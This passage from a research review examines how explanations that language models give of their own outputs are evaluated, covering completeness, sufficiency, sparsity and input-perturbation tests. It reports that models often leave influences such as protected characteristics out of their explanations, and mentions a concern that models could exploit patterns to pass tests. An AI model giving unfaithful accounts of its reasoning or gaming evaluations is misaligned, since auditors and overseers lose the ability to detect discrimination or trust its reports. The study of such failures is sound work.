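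The best selection of features therefore depends on the reader. A student may benefit from a simplified explanation, while a developer looking for a fault needs the omitted detail. An auditor may care more about a small effect of religion than a large effect of income, because only the first could be discrimination. A penalty such as Bassan and colleagues' applies to every feature the network selects, regardless of what the feature represents.

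The way people explain things is a little better suited to oversight. According to research that Kunz and Kuhlmann cite, people prioritize causes that are surprising, intentional or immoral, as well as those with a large effect. A bank could use a similar rule by prompting its model for a short explanation that must include any protected characteristic that affected the decision. The rule would help only if the model could tell when such a characteristic had mattered and reported it. In Arcuschin and colleagues' tests, models often left these influences out even though they were not limited to naming a few factors.

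## Which properties have been examined for self-explanations, and why so unevenly?

Two large reviews count how XAI researchers have evaluated explanations, but neither separates out the explanations that language models give of their own outputs. The reviews therefore show what is normal in XAI, and the evidence that self-explanation research differs has to come from individual papers.

### What XAI researchers have measured

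Nauta and colleagues reviewed papers from twelve computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Of the 312 papers that introduced an XAI method, a third offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked convincing. About 58% included a quantitative evaluation and 22% included a user study; some did both. Of the roughly 180 papers with a quantitative evaluation, 73 measured only one of the twelve Co-12 properties.

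The review ranks the most popular properties without giving totals, but it lists the papers that used each evaluation method. Counting those lists, which cover a slightly larger set of 361 papers, gives a rough picture:

- 62 papers compared explanations with what domain knowledge would lead people to expect, which is a test of plausibility.
- 39 measured the size of an explanation, and eight measured how much a counterfactual changed.
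- 25 compared explanations with reasoning that the researchers knew in advance.
- 24 had people predict the model's output with the help of an explanation.
- 16 kept only the part of the input that the explanation selected and checked whether the output stayed the same, and six removed that part.

XAI researchers had tests for all four properties, though often under other names. Nauta and colleagues classify tests that keep only the selected part, which measure sufficiency, as tests of output-completeness. They put prediction by people, which is close to informativeness, in the same category. Only the 25 papers that compared explanations with known reasoning bear on completeness, meaning coverage of every influence, and not all of them made the comparison for that purpose.

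Dembinsky and colleagues sorted more than 400 metrics from 362 sources into 41 groups of similar methods. Of these groups, 18 directly measure fidelity (their term for correctness and completeness combined), 12 measure plausibility and 5 measure parsimony. The group called sufficiency has only two sources, but a group of tests that change the input according to what the explanation selected has 75. Someone who searched only by name would therefore wrongly conclude that XAI researchers rarely test sufficiency.

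Few of these metrics come from work on prose. Dembinsky and colleagues found direct support in the literature for using 25 of the 41 groups on feature attributions, but only two on natural-language explanations. They think another 15 could be adapted. The figure of two is probably too low, because they left out papers that only reused existing metrics. For instance, they mark explanation size as untried on text, but Nauta and colleagues include text among the types of explanation whose size researchers had measured. Dembinsky and colleagues also ended their database search in January 2025, before much of the work on self-explanations came out.

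### The nearest tests for self-explanations

Herrewijnen and colleagues organised their 2026 assessment of research on self-explanations around plausibility and faithfulness. In a footnote, they leave out simulatability and the monitoring of models' reasoning because they consider both rooted in those two concepts. They therefore do not assess informativeness separately. Leue and colleagues, who write about self-explaining software in general, also concentrate on correctness, which they propose adding to the definition of an explainable system.

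The taxonomy by Van Der Maden and colleagues, presented at a workshop on human-centred XAI in April 2026, is broader. Its six categories are surface, relational, structural, delivery, source and semantic properties. It draws on studies that deliberately varied a property of the explanation to learn which properties affect users. This is a separate question from whether an explanation matches the model's behaviour. For example, a study might show that people trust longer explanations without showing that the extra length covers any more of what influenced the output.

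Mayne, Kearns and colleagues wrote in 2025 that earlier work on self-generated counterfactuals had not addressed minimality. Pawar and colleagues state that their evaluation does not determine how complete an open-ended explanation is. Together with Herrewijnen and colleagues' two-part division, these statements are decent evidence that coverage is uneven, but they are not a count of the literature.

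The table sets the usual XAI tests beside the closest equivalents for self-explanations.

| Property | Usual XAI test | Nearest test for self-explanations | What the nearest test leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Compare the explanation with reasoning known in advance | Plant or alter a factor and check whether the explanation mentions it | Influences that nobody planted or altered |
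| Informativeness | Have people predict the model's output | Have language models predict answers to related inputs, with and without the explanation | How much people would learn |
| Sufficiency | Keep only the selected features | Keep one named factor, or have the model write inputs that fit its explanation | Whether all the named factors together fix the output on realistic inputs |
| Sparsity | Count the features | Count mentions of inserted words that made no difference, or limit the number of words | How many factors a free-text explanation names, and how many of them mattered |
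| Minimality of counterfactuals | Measure the distance from the original input | Compare with the nearest valid counterfactual, on tasks with under 2,000 possible inputs | Minimality for ordinary text |

### Prose is not part of the input

The most obvious obstacle is the form of the explanation, because a researcher can't keep or delete a sentence of reasoning that isn't in the input. XAI researchers had this problem before chatbots. Nauta and colleagues list text among the types of explanation that researchers had given to a model in place of the original input, but not among the types they had removed from it. Pawar and colleagues write that language models' open-ended explanations vary in wording and can be difficult to map to input fields, so they made models choose from fixed names.

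This explains why researchers rarely test prose explanations for sufficiency. But they can give a counterfactual directly back to the model, so the same reason doesn't explain why they neglect minimality.

Pawar and colleagues required exactly three factors, so their main results can't show how many a model would have named by itself. To explore this, they ran a pilot in which GPT-5.4, with reasoning switched off, ranked all the available factors for 40 cases in each task. For the financial clients, the average necessity score fell from 0.359 for the third factor to 0.208 for the fourth, which suggests three is a reasonable cutoff. But in 55% of responses, at least one factor ranked below third scored higher than the weakest of the top three.

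For the risky prompts, the average rose from 0.202 for the third factor to 0.667 for the fourth. An explanation cut off at three factors would then leave out one that mattered more than the third. But many of these prompts contained only three risky passages, so the two averages may come from different sets of prompts. Pawar and colleagues call the pilot exploratory and don't use it to recommend a length.

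### Nobody has a full list of causes

Researchers have no full list of influences to check a language model's explanation against. Dembinsky and colleagues describe the same problem in XAI evaluation generally.

XAI researchers have two ways around this. They can apply an explanation method to a model simple enough to read, such as a small decision tree, and check whether the method recovers the model's reasoning. They can also design the data so that a model has to rely on a particular feature. In a study described by Nauta and colleagues, Oramas and colleagues generated pictures of flowers whose classes differed only in the colour of one area, then checked whether the explanations pointed to that area. This works only if the model learned the intended rule, so Nauta and colleagues recommend reporting the model's accuracy.

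Neither method transfers easily to self-explanations. A decision tree can't describe its own reasoning in prose. A researcher could train a language model on decisions that follow the loan rule, then check whether its explanations mention income, debt and the guarantor. But even perfect accuracy on the training data wouldn't show that the model used only those three features, because it might have kept associations from its earlier training. Arcuschin and colleagues similarly instructed a model to follow a chosen bias, but they did this to validate their search for unmentioned influences, not to score whole explanations.

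This obstacle is well documented, but it affects XAI as well as self-explanation research. At most 25 of the 361 papers in Nauta and colleagues' review had known reasoning to compare an explanation with. So self-explanation research is not as far behind XAI on completeness as the long list of XAI metrics suggests.

### The same question under different names

Some of the gap comes from labels, since researchers have used "faithfulness" for both the inserted-word test of omissions and Mayne, Kang and colleagues' test of prediction. Herrewijnen and colleagues make this usage an explicit choice in a footnote.

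Dembinsky and colleagues defend merging correctness and completeness. They accept that these are different ideas, but argue that the two are too interwoven in practice to evaluate separately. In their view, an explanation misrepresents the model if it leaves out a key feature or adds an irrelevant one.

Researchers can still measure omissions and irrelevant inclusions separately, at least for factors they plant themselves, as Siegel and colleagues did with their hit rate and false-alarm rate. Separate measurements are useful to readers because a single faithfulness score doesn't show whether they should look for causes the model left out or doubt the ones it gave.

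Labels can't explain everything, though, because measures of conciseness and validity are no substitute for measures of sparsity and minimality.

### Hidden causes worry people more than surplus ones

An auditor may miss discrimination if a bank model's explanation omits the influence of religion, but only loses some time if it mentions a postcode that made no difference. Safety researchers may therefore have concentrated on omissions. The timing is consistent with this, since tests for omitted hints and words appeared in 2023, before Siegel and colleagues' correction for irrelevant mentions. But this motive is inferred from what researchers tested. Irrelevant factors also cause problems, as people who oversee a system may use the factors it names to diagnose errors or decide when to escalate a case, which Pawar and colleagues point out.

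A more practical explanation, also an inference, is that omissions are easier to prove than the inclusion of irrelevant factors. If adding a factor reliably changes the answer, that factor had an influence. A researcher who wanted to prove that a factor named in the explanation had no influence would have to rule out its effect in every combination with the other factors, as the guarantor in the loan example shows.

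### XAI methods have a setting for sparsity

Sparsity is easy to measure in XAI because the features in an explanation can be counted, and many methods let the analyst control how many there are. Nauta and colleagues found several papers that trained models with a penalty for complicated explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues note that counterfactual methods often optimise for closeness to the original input when constructing an explanation. They warn that this makes the evaluation circular, since a measure may stop being reliable once a method optimises for it (Goodhart's law).

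The 39 papers that measured size may therefore be less impressive than they look. Reporting that an explanation has five features doesn't show that the features it left out were unimportant, or that it helped anyone understand the model better.

A language model has no such setting, only a prompt. A user can ask for three factors or 90% fewer words, but the prompt provides no check on whether the discarded material affected the output. Bassan and colleagues' training, by contrast, penalises selections that are too large or that fail to preserve the prediction.

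The reviews document that XAI methods have these settings. Researchers may have neglected sparsity in self-explanations because self-explanations lack such settings, but this is an inference. It can't be the whole reason, because counting the factors in an explanation doesn't require a setting. Counting does require a rule for what counts as one factor in prose, since "The applicant's finances are strong" could count as one factor or several.

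### Objections to tests that change the input

Most of the tests in the table change the input and compare the outputs. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests of this kind are unsuitable for self-explanations. If they are right, filling the gaps with more of them would achieve little. Their objections affect how far anyone should trust the results, but they don't explain the uneven coverage, since they also apply to the faithfulness tests that researchers have run many times.

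The argument begins with three assumptions behind these tests, which Jacovi and Goldberg identified in 2020:

- Two models make the same predictions if, and only if, they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if, and only if, its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

Herrewijnen and colleagues contend that all three fail for language models.

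A language model can give different answers, and different explanations, to the same input. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore advise against treating a single run as definitive. Pawar and colleagues partly address this by running each altered input three times with randomness at its minimum. However, their formulas compare all three runs with one original decision, so ordinary variation between runs can look like the effect of a factor.

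Suppose a model repeats its original choice of advisor in 90% of runs on unchanged input, and that the runs are independent. A field with no influence then has a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of appearing to change the choice in at least one of three runs. With 15 such fields, there is a 99% chance (1 − 0.9⁴⁵) that at least one appears to do so. The real variation is probably smaller at the setting Herrewijnen and colleagues used, but they cite research showing that even supposedly deterministic settings produce varying outputs. Rerunning the unchanged input would show how much of each score is noise.

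Nguyen and colleagues' SCSuff deals with the problem more directly because it compares whole distributions of answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues ran two models repeatedly, which helped them separate unpredictable answers from unhelpful explanations.

Small changes in spacing, capital letters or punctuation can alter a language model's answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of removing a comma. Because of this prompt sensitivity, if a test changes an applicant's income and the model's answer changes, the cause might be the new income or just the change in the text.

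Pawar and colleagues use reworded passages to measure the problem, but they don't remove it from their main results. Arcuschin and colleagues' design is better protected because it looks for decisions that shift mainly in one direction, whereas random sensitivity to wording should shift about as many decisions towards approval as towards rejection. The design would still give misleading results if the rewriting had a consistent side effect, such as making every application that mentions a religion sound more formal.

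This sensitivity may also not be a flaw in the test. If a comma changed the verdict, the comma was one of its causes, and a complete explanation would mention it. Few people would want such an explanation, but they might well want to know that their loan depended on punctuation. The sensitivity is a more serious problem for tests of sufficiency and necessity, which are meant to measure the effect of a fact, such as the applicant's income, and not the effect of its wording.

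A language model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. Some models still assign a sentiment to a text after researchers remove every word that expresses one. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that this could be evidence against an explanation, because removing the words it cites should affect the model's answer if the model relied on them.

The test gives the wrong result when an explanation correctly cites stored knowledge. Suppose a model labels a review negative based on stored knowledge that critics hated the film, and its explanation says so. The explanation is correct, but removing words from the review can't confirm it. Invented cases reduce the problem. Pawar and colleagues used made-up clients, so the models couldn't have had stored knowledge about them. The models could still have relied on general assumptions about what kind of advisor suits a wealthy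 retiree.

Parts of the input can't be assumed to contribute independently, because some are redundant. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that removing a feature may have no effect if another carries the same information. Pawar and colleagues score factors one at a time, which leaves this part of the objection unanswered.

**Unnatural inputs.** Altered text may be so odd that the model refuses to respond, and text written by a language model may contain patterns that it or another model recognises. Herrewijnen and colleagues worry that models could exploit such patterns to pass a test. SCSuff carries this risk because the model writes its own test cases. Pawar and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary requests and risky passages that it had written itself. It doesn't seem to have benefited, as its correlations on that task were only slightly above the average for all eight model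 settings.

XAI researchers have faced similar criticism for years, and Nauta and colleagues describe several remedies. Hooker and colleagues removed the most important features and retrained the model on what was left, but this tests a different model from the one that gave the explanation. Chang and colleagues replaced the removed features with content from a generative network, and Ismail and colleagues replaced them with values from the original data. Outsiders can use realistic replacements like these to test a commercial language model that they can't retrain from scratch.

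Mayne, Kang and colleagues went further by choosing pairs of real cases instead of artificial inputs for most of their datasets. Their design probably addresses the objections best among recent ones, because it removes nothing and treats stored knowledge as part of the behaviour the reader has to predict. But it measures informativeness, so it can't replace tests of completeness or sufficiency.

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose also judging self-explanations by their actionability, or how far they help people make informed decisions and take effective action. Researchers could measure this by comparing people's accuracy, speed and workload with and without explanations. The proposal comes from an opinion paper and has no experimental support yet. The other properties would still matter, since nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, as Herrewijnen and colleagues say. For instance,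 advice to find a guarantor helps a rejected applicant only if having a guarantor is sufficient for approval.
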